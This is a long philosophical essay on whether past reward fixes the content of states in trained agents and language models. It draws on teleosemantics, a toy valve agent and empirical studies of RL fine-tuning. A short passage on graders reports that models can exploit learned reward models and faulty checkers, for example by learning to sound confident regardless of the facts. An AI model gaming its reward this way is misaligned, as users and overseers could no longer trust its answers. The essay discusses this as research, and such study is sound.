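Each state S_x has the truth condition f(x) if two conditions hold. First, a single mechanism turns each S_x into an action A_x. Second, the mechanism has its present form because, for the values of x that came up in training, doing A_x in S_x earned reward when f(x) was true and not otherwise.

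Here f is a rule that takes each value of v to a depth, so f(0.6) is that the water is 60 cm deep. If the float sticks while the real depth is 30 cm, V is false. (Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Nicholas Shea have developed theories of representation that also start from histories of selection or learning.)

This partly answers Ludwig. The update rule responds only to a number, but that number depended on the true depth, so the training was sensitive to the water itself and not just to the float. The example does not show how reward could shape the way many beliefs and desires work together, which the insult case requires.

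The mechanism might have content as well as the state. *Structural Content* (2022) argues that connections installed by learning can carry content that helps explain what a system does, even though the system never uses that content explicitly in its reasoning. On this view, w could carry something like the information that deeper water calls for a wider opening. This would be a kind of implicit belief, whereas V's being at 0.6 is about the water now.

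The restated formula has a gap, however, because more than one rule fits the training. Let g be a rule that agrees with f at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 but takes 0.6 to a depth of 30 cm. Every reward the agent received is consistent with g. We can't easily exclude g by asking what the program *would* have rewarded at 60 cm. Suppose the program had a bug that, between 55 and 65 cm, would have made it reward only shutting the drain. Since the water was never at those depths in training, the bug affected no weight, and the agent would be just the same without it. It would be odd if the bug changed what V means at 0.6.

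A better response is to ask why the mechanism did well in training. It was rewarded because v was proportional to the depth, and this relation also holds at 60 cm. The rule g adds an exception that played no part in the mechanism's success. This seems a good reason to prefer f, but it assumes that we can identify the one relation that explains the success, which is harder when several candidate relations held every time the mechanism was rewarded.

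It is also uncertain whether language models have the right sort of mechanism. The state about the pump presumably has parts for the pump, the replacement and the date, and these parts also occur in states that did lead to rewarded answers. If one mechanism handles all the combinations, a rule could give a truth condition to a new combination. But a model may have learned to combine such parts in pre-training, before there was any reward. That need not rule out a role for reward, since learning can recruit an existing connection by strengthening it instead of building a new one, as Lockery and Stich point out. Reward would still have to explain why the mechanism now guides the model's answers.

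Researchers could look for evidence of this inside a model by finding a component that handles facts from files in the cases that training rewarded, disabling it, and checking whether the model also loses track of the pump. If it did, the pump case would depend on the same component as the rewarded cases. They would then need to compare the model with a version from before the rewards began, to see whether reward had changed how the model used the component.

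## Comparison with theories that ground content in selection history

Like the historical reading, teleosemantics holds that a state's past fixes what it means now, and it has done so since the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), teleosemantic theories derive the content of mental states from functions. Most of their defenders think that a thing's function is whatever led past selection to favour things of its type. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts, by pumping it, helped animals to survive and reproduce. A heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we call it damaged. Teleosemantics explains false beliefs in a similar way, as states that fall short of a standard set in the past.

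Evolution can't be the only source of such standards. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) points out that we care about iPads, which played no part in the evolution of our species. The main teleosemantic theories therefore allow learning to supply functions too, so they can apply to a trained network.

### Signals and the systems that use them

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a representation passes from a producer, which makes it, to a consumer, which responds to it. Selection or learning must have fitted the two to each other. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive for cover. The slap means that there is danger at that place and time, because in the past diving helped beavers survive only when the slap corresponded to such danger. Many slaps may be false alarms, but diving when there is no danger only wastes energy, so the false alarms don't explain why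 beavers still dive.

In the valve agent, the sensor produces U, and the mechanism that moves the drain responds to it. Training strengthened that response when the tank was full, so U means that the tank is full, as the historical formula also implies. Millikan's theory has a counterpart to the rule f, which gave the float a meaning at a depth that never occurred in training. The length and direction of a honeybee's dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, so a dance can have content even if no bee has performed it before.

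Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that a signal can have the job of guiding behaviour without being true or false. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this overlooks the difference between correlation and correspondence. A correlation holds between types of event over many occasions, as when the tank is full 90 of the 100 times that U comes on. A correspondence holds between one signal and one state of affairs, and the consumer's function determines which correspondence the signal is supposed to have. In one of their examples, a car with automatic headlights leaves the road dark because its signal didn't match the light outside, so the signal's failure explains the car's. This seems to be enough for U to be false after a splash, though few people would say that the car *believes* it is still daytime.

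### Desires with a history

David Papineau's theory is much closer to success semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account of belief as an adaptation of Ramsey's and Whyte's. On his view, a desire is for whatever effect led some past process to favour it, whether through natural selection or an individual's learning from reward. He then derives the content of beliefs from the content of desires, much as Whyte's belief principle does.

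Once past reward fixes what desires are for, success semantics becomes a version of teleosemantics rather than a rival to it. Papineau had developed this version by the early 1990s, and success semantics shares its difficulties. For example, someone can want to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, although no past process favoured this desire for its effect. Papineau could reply that the desire combines concepts that already have content because of their role in simpler beliefs and desires. The language model's state about the new pump needed a similar answer.

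Selection history does help with the objection that false beliefs sometimes lead to success. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey comes across a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but the belief hasn't performed its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Papineau can therefore explain what was wrong with the belief on this trip, whereas Whyte had to argue that it would have led to failure in combination with some other desire.

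The same paper gives a formula that covers creatures without desires. Suppose a system responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the system's purpose is to bring about some end E. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E. The argument about frozen models left unclear what "success" would mean if we denied premise 1, that success semantics needs a desire. On this account, an action succeeds if it brings about the end that selection or learning gave the system.

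It can be hard to say which of a component's effects is its end. Drinking gets water into an animal's body, which keeps the animal alive, which lets it have offspring. Papineau chooses the most immediate effect that a component is supposed to have, so thirst achieves its end when the water goes in, even if a diseased stomach then makes the water useless. The most immediate effect of the valve agent's mechanism is an open drain, which doesn't depend on the water level, but training never favoured open drains as such. The most immediate effect it did favour was a drain position that matched the level, and opening the drain achieves that only when the tank is full.

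### What counts as a representation

Nicholas Shea's theory is stricter about which systems have representations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the system must produce some outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions. Something must also have stabilised that outcome, such as natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival. The system must produce the outcome through internal parts that carry information about the environment or mirror its structure.

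A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the first requirement. If it also responded to light, it would barely meet it. The valve agent opens the drain in response to a single sensor, so U is probably not a representation on this theory. U might become one if the engineers added a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank that could also switch it on.

Shea's addition of survival may matter for frozen models. The tank's owners would scrap an agent that let the tank overflow, so U helps keep the agent in service each time it opens the drain of a full tank. If staying in service counts as survival for a machine, U could gain a function from its history after training, even though the model's weights no longer change. This is a stretch, because Shea had organisms in mind.

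### What desire adds

Teleosemantics can assign content to parts of a system that never cause an action directly. Some parts of our visual system detect edges, and others use the results to identify the objects in front of us. Papineau counts the edge detectors' signals as representations because the later parts process them in ways that suit edges. Success semantics applies to states that combine with desires to cause actions, so it explains less about an edge detector or the middle layers of a large network.

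Although this is a reason to think that functions alone could determine content and that we should drop desire from the theory, Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is a reason to keep it. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that responds to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

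On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf around. Pietroski thinks it means that there is something red, because if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly join the snorf. Success semantics can agree with Pietroski. Seeing red ends the kimu's urge and reinforces the climb, so they want red, and B is true when there is something red. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's answer by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. It would be a better reason for us, but it doesn't explain why the kimu would walk up to the flag.

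The kimu also show that anyone who holds a historical theory of desire has to choose which history determines what a desire is for. Papineau's account allows both natural selection and reward to do this, and in this case they lead to different answers. If we count only what rewarded the kimu during their lives, they want to see red, which fits their behavior.

We would also lose the distinction between a function and a goal, which Butlin treats as two different ways for something to be subject to a standard. AlexNet, a network that labels images, has a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas. Training preserved the weights through which this pattern leads to the label "panda", so labelling pandas is part of the network's function. But like a heart, AlexNet has a function without trying to achieve anything. If having a function is enough for content, U has content in the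 same sense as the panda pattern. That may be the right conclusion about U, but it gives us little reason to call U a belief.

### Fine-tuning as a history of selection

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply teleosemantics to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), which they first circulated as a draft in 2023. A language model processes words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. We might wonder whether any of these are about dogs or rainstorms, or whether they only reflect how people use the words "dog" and "rainstorm". The paper argues that a state inside a model refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions:

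1. The state stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

Their case for the first condition is that people who live in the world wrote the text the models learn from. The models' link to the world is indirect, but so is our own link to quarks and ancient cities, which most of us know about only from books and other people.

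The second condition is harder to meet because a model that learns to predict text might only ever need information about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune chatbots to be helpful, harmless and accurate, and whether an answer is accurate depends on how things are. Internal states that help a model to give true answers survive this training because of the information they carry. (*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* replies that fine-tuning directs these states towards human beliefs instead.)

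In a 2025 draft, Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrated the argument with direct preference optimisation. In this method, judges choose the more truthful of two answers, and training then changes the weights to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. It uses no reward model and computes no separate reward. The historical formula is stated only in terms of reward, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover a model trained this way.

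It would be odd if the content of a model's beliefs depended on whether it was trained with a reward or directly on judges' choices, since the same judgments could have been used either way. Reward mattered because it set a standard for the model's outputs and shaped the weights accordingly, and the judges' choices do this too. We should therefore widen the formula to include any signal that favoured some of a model's outputs over others according to whether P. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough, for example in board-game networks like Othello-GPT. Nothing in that training rates what the network does, so it is harder to find anything that plays the role of desire.

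They also say that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language, so their two conditions are weaker than what success semantics requires for belief. But a frozen model can still meet both conditions, because the selection they require is in the past.

### Whether training is selection

Natural selection works on a population. Organisms vary at random, and those that do better leave more offspring. Training usually changes a single network repeatedly, and a formula determines the direction of each change. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this the crucial difference, but don't think it matters to teleosemantics. They argue that in both cases optimisation gives us a clear sense of a goal and of the difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

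This reply is too quick, because the difference affects *why* a feature is there. A trait spreads by natural selection after earlier instances of it have worked. Training can install a response that the network has never tried. Suppose we train a new valve agent by supervision, giving it the correct answer, "open", whenever U is on. The standard rule for making the correct answer more probable is then

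θ ← θ + α · (1 − p)

With α = 1 and θ = 0 at the start, the first answer raises θ to 0.50 and the second raises it to 0.88. The original agent reached the same values through two rewards that depended on its opening the drain, but the new agent can reach them without ever moving the drain.

Training by reward is closer to natural selection than training by supervision is. The valve agent varied its actions at random, and the rewards strengthened those that worked. The training didn't select among agents with different weights, but when an animal learns from reward, there is no selection among animals either. If functions required a population of rivals, the bird that learned to eat red pellets would acquire no functions by learning, which few defenders of teleosemantics would accept. Justin Garson has proposed that differential retention can count as selection even when nothing makes copies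 of itself, which would cover some of the changes in a brain as it learns.

In one respect, training may give functions a firmer basis than evolution does. A useless gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Under the valve agent's rule, however, the average update to each weight depends on that weight's own effect on expected reward, so a weight that doesn't affect the reward isn't consistently changed in either direction.

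Another worry is that U may owe its function to the intentions of the engineers who chose what to reward. Its content would then depend on the content of those intentions, and teleosemantics was supposed to explain content without assuming that something else already has it. But the engineers' intentions affected θ only through the program. If they had meant to reward draining full tanks but had connected the gauge backwards, the agent would have learned to shut the drain when U came on. The rewards the agent actually received explain the weight, whatever the engineers intended.

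A problem similar to that of the frozen model arises in biology. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of an emu's ancestors for flying, but the emu's wings no longer have that function. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore tie functions to *recent* selection. This creates a difficulty for traits that have stopped varying, since selection requires variation. Peter Schwartz suggested that such a trait keeps its function as long as it is still useful.

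A frozen weight doesn't vary either. On a view like Schwartz's, U would still have its function on the original tank but might lose it at the fire station, where the tanks should be full. Content would then depend on both past reward and present usefulness. This is reasonable, but it loses an advantage of the historical reading. If a model's states lose their content as soon as acting on them stops being useful, we can no longer say that the blocking program was *wrong* about the arrows after they switched.

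### Swampman and weights that arose by chance

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that an accident in a swamp produces an exact physical copy of him. "Swampman" would talk like Davidson, and his friends would notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so standard teleosemantic theories imply that he has no beliefs or desires. Davidson's own theory of content was also historical, and he raised the case as a possible objection to it.

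The equivalent for a large language model would be billions of weights falling into place by chance, which is too unlikely to take seriously. But such a case is easy to arrange for the valve agent. Suppose the engineers give a new agent a random starting weight that happens to be 0.88, then freeze the agent without testing it. It behaves exactly like the trained agent, but its U has no content on Millikan's theory or Papineau's, because nothing has ever favoured its response to U. Its U has no content on the historical formula either, as with the weight set by hand. On the present-tendency version of the dispositional reading, its U has whatever content the trained agent's U has.

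Defenders of historical theories have replied to Swampman in several ways. Karen Neander argues that because we are used to finding that anything organised like an eye has a history of selection, we wrongly attribute functions to Swampman's eyes, and that we make the same mistake about his thoughts. Millikan and Neander also compare content to water. Someone in 1700 could naturally have thought that there could be water that wasn't H2O, but they would have been mistaken about what water is. We may be similarly mistaken about what a belief is if we think Swampman could have one.

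Papineau allows that Swampman might have beliefs. He takes teleosemantics to be a claim only about what beliefs are in the actual world, so a merely possible exception is irrelevant. Critics have answered that actual cases like Swampman's would undermine this reply, and the chance valve agent is an actual case, or could quickly be built. Papineau could still deny that the agent's U has any content, and it is easier to accept that U has no content than that Swampman has no beliefs.

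One reason it is easier is that Swampman seems to have states with content partly because he seems conscious. If his experience depends only on the present state of his brain, then whenever he has a sensation of red, it seems to him that there is something red, and that already looks like a state with content. Nobody needs to think that the valve agent has experiences, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

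Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report Shea's more moderate view that Swampman has no settled content at first, but his states can acquire it as he interacts with the world and learns what works. A frozen agent can't learn in this way, so it could acquire content only through something like its survival in deployment or, for a language model, through what happens in a conversation. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) mentions Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that models may gain world-directed functions from material in their context.

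The case would also change if the engineers made a thousand agents with random weights, tried each on the tank and kept the one that did best. This is selection among random variants, so it resembles evolution more closely than ordinary training does. It explains why an agent with a weight of 0.88 is now on the tank, but not how that agent got the weight, which was by luck. If a function required that further explanation, many traits that arose by mutation would have no function in the first animals that natural selection favoured for having them.

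Those who reject the historical verdict can use a theory of function that doesn't refer to the past. On Bence Nanay's theory, a trait's function is to do whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have the function of seeing from the start. A valve agent has no fitness, and if we replace fitness with usefulness to its owner, we return to deployment functions and contents borrowed from the people who use the agent. The chance agent is a hard case for both sides. It seems arbitrary to deny its U the content that an identical agent's U has, but nothing in the agent itself makes opening the drain after a splash a mistake.

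### Copies and imitators

Copying a trained file differs from producing the same weights by accident, because past rewards also explain the copy's weights. Millikan also allows a new item to derive its function from that of whatever produced it, and a program that copies files has the function of preserving their contents. So the copy's U can have the same content as the original's under all the historical theories, although under Shea's this is true only if the original's U was already a representation.

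Success semantics differs from the rest of teleosemantics in how it treats a faulty copy. Suppose a copying error changes 0.88 to −0.88, so that the agent shuts the drain about 71% of the time when U is on. On Millikan's theory, this agent's U can still mean that the tank is full, because the mechanism that responds to U is still supposed to open the drain even though it usually fails to, just as a damaged heart is still supposed to pump. The historical formula gives this U no content, because it applies only if U is disposed to cause the opening that earned reward.

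Neither answer is obviously right. If someone repaired the file, it would be natural to say that the agent had been right about full tanks all along but had responded to them wrongly. But success semantics explains a state's content by the actions it helps to cause, and this state mostly causes the opposite action. So even with historical desires included, success semantics differs from Millikan's theory, because it requires more of the state's present behaviour.

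The imitator is the agent that reached 0.88 from two correct answers. Suppose the original valve agent was its teacher and supplied those answers. Butlin denied that such an imitator is an agent, but that does not settle whether its U has content.

The water played no part in the student's own training, so the student could do well as long as its U corresponded to the teacher's answer. If content depends on what a system's own learning stabilised, as it may on Shea's theory, U means at most something like "the teacher would open the drain here".

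But the teacher's rewards do help to explain the student's weight, which fits well with Millikan's idea of derived functions. If the engineers' procedure has the function of passing on the teacher's behaviour, and that behaviour has the function of draining full tanks, then the student's response to U also has the function of draining full tanks. Similarly, a child who learns from a parent to avoid a certain mushroom has a belief about poison, even though neither has ever been ill from eating it.

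But an engineer who knew nothing about the tank could have supplied the same answers by typing "open" twice, and the student's training would have been identical. If U means "full" only when the answers came from the rewarded agent, its content depends on events that left no trace in the student or its training data. Someone who judges content by present dispositions will find this absurd. A defender of inheritance can reply that whose footprint something is also depends on who made it, even if someone else could have left an identical one. That is a fair reply, but the comparison is limited because U, unlike a footprint, has to guide what the student does.

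This matters for language models because pre-training and instruction tuning are both forms of imitation. If imitation passes content on, a model may have acquired a great deal of content from the people it imitates before it received any reward.

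## What the reward selected for

So far the valve agent's gauge has always been accurate, so we didn't need to ask whether U was about the water or about the gauge. Real graders make mistakes and can reward actions they shouldn't. Anyone who thinks past reward determines a state's content has to say whether that content is what was true or what the grader registered.

### The gauge, the tank and the light

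Suppose the engineers replace the agent's sensor with a warning light that has its own float in the tank. U comes on when the agent detects that the light is on. The program still rewards opening the drain when the gauge reads "full" and shutting it otherwise. Training lasts 1,000 episodes. Only the gauge is wrong in 10 of them, only the light is wrong in 50, and both are right in the other 940.

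U could mean that the gauge reads "full", that the tank is full, or that the light is on. For each candidate meaning, we can count how often an agent would have earned reward by opening the drain exactly when that condition held. We can also count how often U matched the condition.

| Possible truth condition of U | Episodes in which acting on it would earn reward | Episodes in which U matches it |
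|---|---|---|
| The gauge reads "full" | 1,000 | 940 |
| The tank is full | 990 | 950 |
| The light is on | 940 | 1,000 |

A model that acted on the true water level would miss the reward in the 10 episodes when the gauge was wrong. A model that acted on the light would miss it in those 10 and in the 50 when the light was wrong.

If U means whatever best predicts reward, U is about the gauge. The historical formula, taken literally, gives the same result, because it requires that opening the drain earned reward when P held "and not otherwise", and only the gauge's reading meets that requirement without exception. If U means whatever it matches best, U is about the light. The tank comes second by both measures, although most of us would say U is about the tank.

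The program computes the reward from the gauge's reading, so nothing could predict the reward better than that reading, whatever the numbers in the example. If the gauge had been wrong in 300 episodes, acting on its reading would still have earned 1,000 rewards. The voltage in the wire between the gauge and the program predicts the reward just as well.

This result is especially odd for a frozen model. The engineers unplugged the gauge when they deployed the agent, so if U means that the gauge reads "full", U has been false ever since, no matter how full the tank was. U could instead mean that the gauge *would* read "full" if someone plugged it in again, but then we would have to specify which gauge and which program, as we did when we asked what would reinforce the agent if training resumed.

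### Looking behind the grader

A better approach is to ask why opening the drain when U was on tended to earn reward. Iwan Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) borrows an example from Shea. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but it has kept this disposition because those things tended to be flies, so it fails if it catches one that isn't a fly. In the same way, the valve agent came to open the drain when U was on because the tank tended to be full then.

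The gauge mattered only because it let the water level affect the reward. If it had given random readings, half of them "full", the average change in θ would have been zero and the agent would have learned nothing. The agent would have learned the same thing if the engineers had used another device that tracked the water equally well.

We can identify what U means by looking for the nearest condition that affected both the agent's state and what the program rewarded. That condition was the water level, since the gauge had no effect on U and the light had no effect on which action the program rewarded. A critic could object that if the tank was full whenever an inlet pump had run for three hours, U might mean that the pump has run for three hours. But the pump affected U and the gauge only by filling the tank, so the water level is the nearer condition.

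This suggests a change to the historical formula. P need not have held every time the action earned reward, as long as P is the nearest condition that explains both why S occurred and why doing A in S tended to earn reward. With this change, an action can earn reward without succeeding, even in training. If the gauge misreads a half-empty tank as full and the agent opens the drain, the program gives it a reward of 1, but the action has failed. The standard of success is no longer just the rule written in the program, because that rule mentions only the gauge, and we also have to know what the gauge was attached to. We can still find this out without interpreting U, so the change does not reintroduce Whyte's circle.

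The revised formula gives a less welcome result when the light and the gauge are wrong for the same reason. Suppose foam sometimes lifts the light's float and also makes the gauge read "full". The nearest condition behind both is then water *or foam* at the rim, so that is what U means, and the agent makes no mistake when it drains foam. This fairly describes what the agent learned, though not what the engineers wanted it to learn.

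### What the agent could detect

If we instead exclude the gauge because the agent had no information about it, then U is about the light, and a faulty light can never make U false. Nothing in the agent's input distinguished the 10 episodes when the gauge misread, so it couldn't have learned to follow the gauge in them. Its input didn't distinguish the 50 episodes when the light was wrong either.

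When the grader's mistakes follow a pattern, it matters what the agent can detect. Suppose the gauge sticks at "full" on cold mornings and the agent also has a thermometer. The agent can earn more reward by learning to open the drain on cold mornings, whatever the light shows. This habit comes from the gauge's fault rather than from the water level. The 10 random misreadings could not produce such a habit, because they did not correlate with any of the agent's inputs. So a grader that is seldom wrong, but always in the same recognisable circumstances, may distort what a model learns more than one that is often wrong at random.

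Another proposal is that U means "full" because the engineers wanted full tanks drained. This gives the expected answer even in the foam case, but the engineers' intentions affected θ only through the program. It isn't even clear that developers' purposes would make a language model represent the world. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* treats these systems as models in the scientific sense. On Ruyant's account, they directly represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct.

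### Raters and the facts

When people rate a language model's answers, the reward depends on the rater's opinion, which may differ from the fact in question. The text the model learned from is usually but not always right about such facts.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* gives an answer that favours the gauge. It argues that the internal features of a model that has only been pre-trained represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects those features towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. The paper also argues that understanding does not require states directed at the world, so it does not conclude that such models understand nothing.

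Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that a language model's history of selection is connected to the world through the raters. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry, so the animal that has the representation also bears the consequences of its errors. A rater, by contrast, compares text with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that the people who supply the text and the ratings can easily distort the truth.

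The valve agent also received only a number, but that number still depended on the water. Cojocariu's comparison with the frog is more persuasive as an argument that the standard of success isn't the model's own, since nothing bad happens to a language model that gives a false answer. By that reasoning, though, the valve agent has no standard of its own either, and the objection applies to any system that learns from someone else's scores.

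Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon use words like "outside" differently, because going outside would kill them, but the model still suggests stepping out for fresh air. Cojocariu concludes from this that the model tracks only text about a world. But the suggestion is bad advice because it is about going outside. Even if the model's states are instead about conditions on Earth, they still have content, just as a map of Earth still represents Earth on Mars. The blocking program was in a similar position after the arrows switched meanings.

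Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, thinks that fine-tuning with human ratings can direct a model at the facts. If the most likely continuation of a sentence is false, nothing in pre-training penalizes it for being false. But raters are often told to judge whether an answer is honest or helpful, so fine-tuning can discourage false answers *because* they are false.

Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, because people still write "Warsaw".

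The case is harder if the fine-tuning takes place during those few weeks. The raters haven't heard the news, so they reward "Warsaw". The text and the raters now share an error, as the light and the gauge did with the foam. For this answer alone, the nearest condition behind both the model's state and the reward is that people *believe* Warsaw is the capital, which supports *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*.

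But a model probably doesn't learn each capital by a separate mechanism. If the same mechanism handles two hundred countries, and its answers earned reward because the raters knew the right capitals, then its success depended on the facts. We can then call its state about Poland false, just as the float could be wrong about a depth that never came up in training. The human-belief interpretation is stronger for subjects where raters are wrong in general, or where they judge only whether an answer sounds right.

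Experiments might help to decide whether the reward selected for internal states that fit the facts or ones that fit the text. Williams suggests changing a model's internal states to fit either the real relations between countries and capitals or the statistics of words, and seeing which change improves its answers more. The two can differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. When they pushed a model's internal state for a city away from the city's true coordinates, the model became worse at saying which country the city was in. But they did not test whether the states fit word statistics instead, and neither of their models had learned from human ratings.

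### Other sources of reward

A reward model trained on human ratings estimates those ratings, which are themselves estimates of how good an answer is. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that a learned reward model is only an approximation and that the model in training can find the cases it scores wrongly. If a reward model gives high scores to confident answers, a language model can learn to sound confident regardless of whether the facts support its answers.

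A program can sometimes check answers directly, for example by running tests on code. According to the same guide, an advantage of such a program is that it gives the same answer the same score every time, but consistent scores can still be wrong. Arunkumar V and Gandhudi (2026) studied what happens when the checker is faulty in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They used sets of access rules covering 124,416 possible situations, for which an exact checker could list every minimal set of reasons that would justify a decision. They trained language models with seven worse checkers, including one that looked only at the final decision and one that used outdated rules, and scored the same answers with the exact checker.

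The researchers could predict which kind of failure the training would produce by auditing a checker's errors without any model and running a short pilot. These errors therefore shaped what the models learned to do, unlike the valve agent's 10 random misreadings. To say what a state in such a model means, we would have to know whether the model uses it because of the correct rules or because of the checker's particular fault.

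Proof checkers come closest to accepting only what is true. If a sound checker accepts a proof, the proof is valid, so it hardly matters whether we say the reward selected for accepted proofs or valid ones. But the reward may depend on more than the final verdict. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model wrote programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and got partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification. Its average score on the validation problems was only 0.022 before this training. The score rose quickly, but the paper warns that the rise doesn't by itself show that the model got better at verification.

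Even a perfect proof checker verifies only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification describes what anyone wanted. It also can't check whether building 6 has a new pump. So the graders that leave the least doubt about what they reward also cover the fewest of the beliefs we might want to attribute to a language model.

### How much of the model reward changes

On the historical reading, reward can determine a state's content only if the reward explains what the state does now. Several research groups have measured how much of a language model changes when it is trained with reward.

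Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training with seven algorithms, including direct preference optimisation. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, 86% had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. In one run they followed closely, about 8% of the weights had received updates that cancelled each other out, so the rewards had no lasting effect on those weights.

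Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training changes few weights mainly when its examples are close to what the model would already write, so the low figures don't seem to be due to reward as such. When they fine-tuned a model by supervision on its own best answers, about 9% of the weights changed, whereas direct preference optimisation on unfamiliar text changed more than 90%.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) corrected these figures with a more careful test of whether a stored weight had changed. They found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Much of the difference comes from rounding. In the number format that developers commonly use, a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is rounded away (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed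 RL*, 2026). When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights changed too.

They also found that the pre-trained model largely determines *where* the changes occur. Five training runs that started from the same model, but used different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. When the researchers rearranged some layers of another model without changing its behaviour, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers. We can therefore infer little from the list of changed weights about what the reward was for. The direction of the changes may depend more on the particular run, since *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two rewarded models were almost at right angles.

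Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used a reward to train a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion weights by adjusting only 13 numbers, which took up 26 bytes. The model then solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. School mathematics cannot fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

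### Old states with new uses

Counting weights doesn't show what happened to the model's internal states. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) came closer to the comparison needed in the pump case. For each of two base models, they trained one copy with reward and another with supervision, using the same mathematical data. They then used a sparse crosscoder, which describes the activity of several models using one shared set of features. Most features were common to the base and trained models, but supervision added many new ones while reward added few.

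The rewarded models also improved on general questions unrelated to their training. Shi and colleagues took the questions that a rewarded model answered correctly and its base model did not, and identified the features that were more active in the rewarded model on every test. They found 50 such features in one model and 16 in the other. Switching these features off made the rewarded models get 14% to 46% of these questions wrong, depending on the model and the test. Turning the same features up in the base models, without further training, let them answer 12.5% to 56% of these questions correctly.

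According to *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use ways of reasoning it already has. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a pattern of activity taken from a base model makes a model fine-tuned for reasoning go back and reconsider its steps, but doesn't have this effect in the base model. Fine-tuning seems to have given an existing pattern a new use, though this experiment doesn't separate the effect of reward from that of other fine-tuning.

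The same thing happened in the valve agent. Before training began, the agent already had U, and U already responded to water. Reward changed only θ, which changed what U caused the agent to do. In success semantics, that is enough for reward to affect content without creating any new states.

Suppose a pre-trained model has a state that corresponds to Warsaw being the capital of Poland. It may use this state to complete a quiz, and also to write a wrong answer for a character who is bad at geography. In both cases pre-training favoured likely text, whether or not it was true. If raters then reward true answers, the model will come to rely on the state when someone asks it a question, because answers based on it were true. Reward has then given the state a role like that of a belief, even if pre-training produced the state and its link to Poland.

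*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model has content. The models' impressive abilities come mostly from pre-training, and GPT-3 did better on many tasks than earlier models fine-tuned for them. But a procedure can contribute little to a system's abilities and still set the standard for their use. In the valve agent, for example, the sensor alone detects water, and a single weight connects it to the drain.

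The objection is harder to answer when the pre-trained model already behaved as the reward required. In the valve agent, the average change in θ is proportional to p · (1 − p), which is 0.25 when the agent opens the drain half the time but about 0.01 when it opens the drain 99% of the time. If a language model almost always answered "Warsaw" before anyone rated it, reward explains very little of why it does so now. The historical reading is therefore weakest for what the model knew best before fine-tuning, unless the answer depends on a mechanism that reward shaped in other cases.

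The language model's belief about the pump in building 6 needs a similar defence. Reward may have strengthened a general habit of working out answers from the text in front of the model, and raters may have rewarded those answers because they were true. If so, reward could supply the standard by which the answer about the warranty is right or wrong. But it would not explain why part of the model's state is about a *pump*. We would have to look for that explanation in the text the model learned to imitate.

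## What fine-tuning and continual learning do to content

Developers usually train a deployed model further and release it again, and the new training may reward something the earlier training did not. If past reward fixed what the model's states mean, we need to know what later training does to those meanings.

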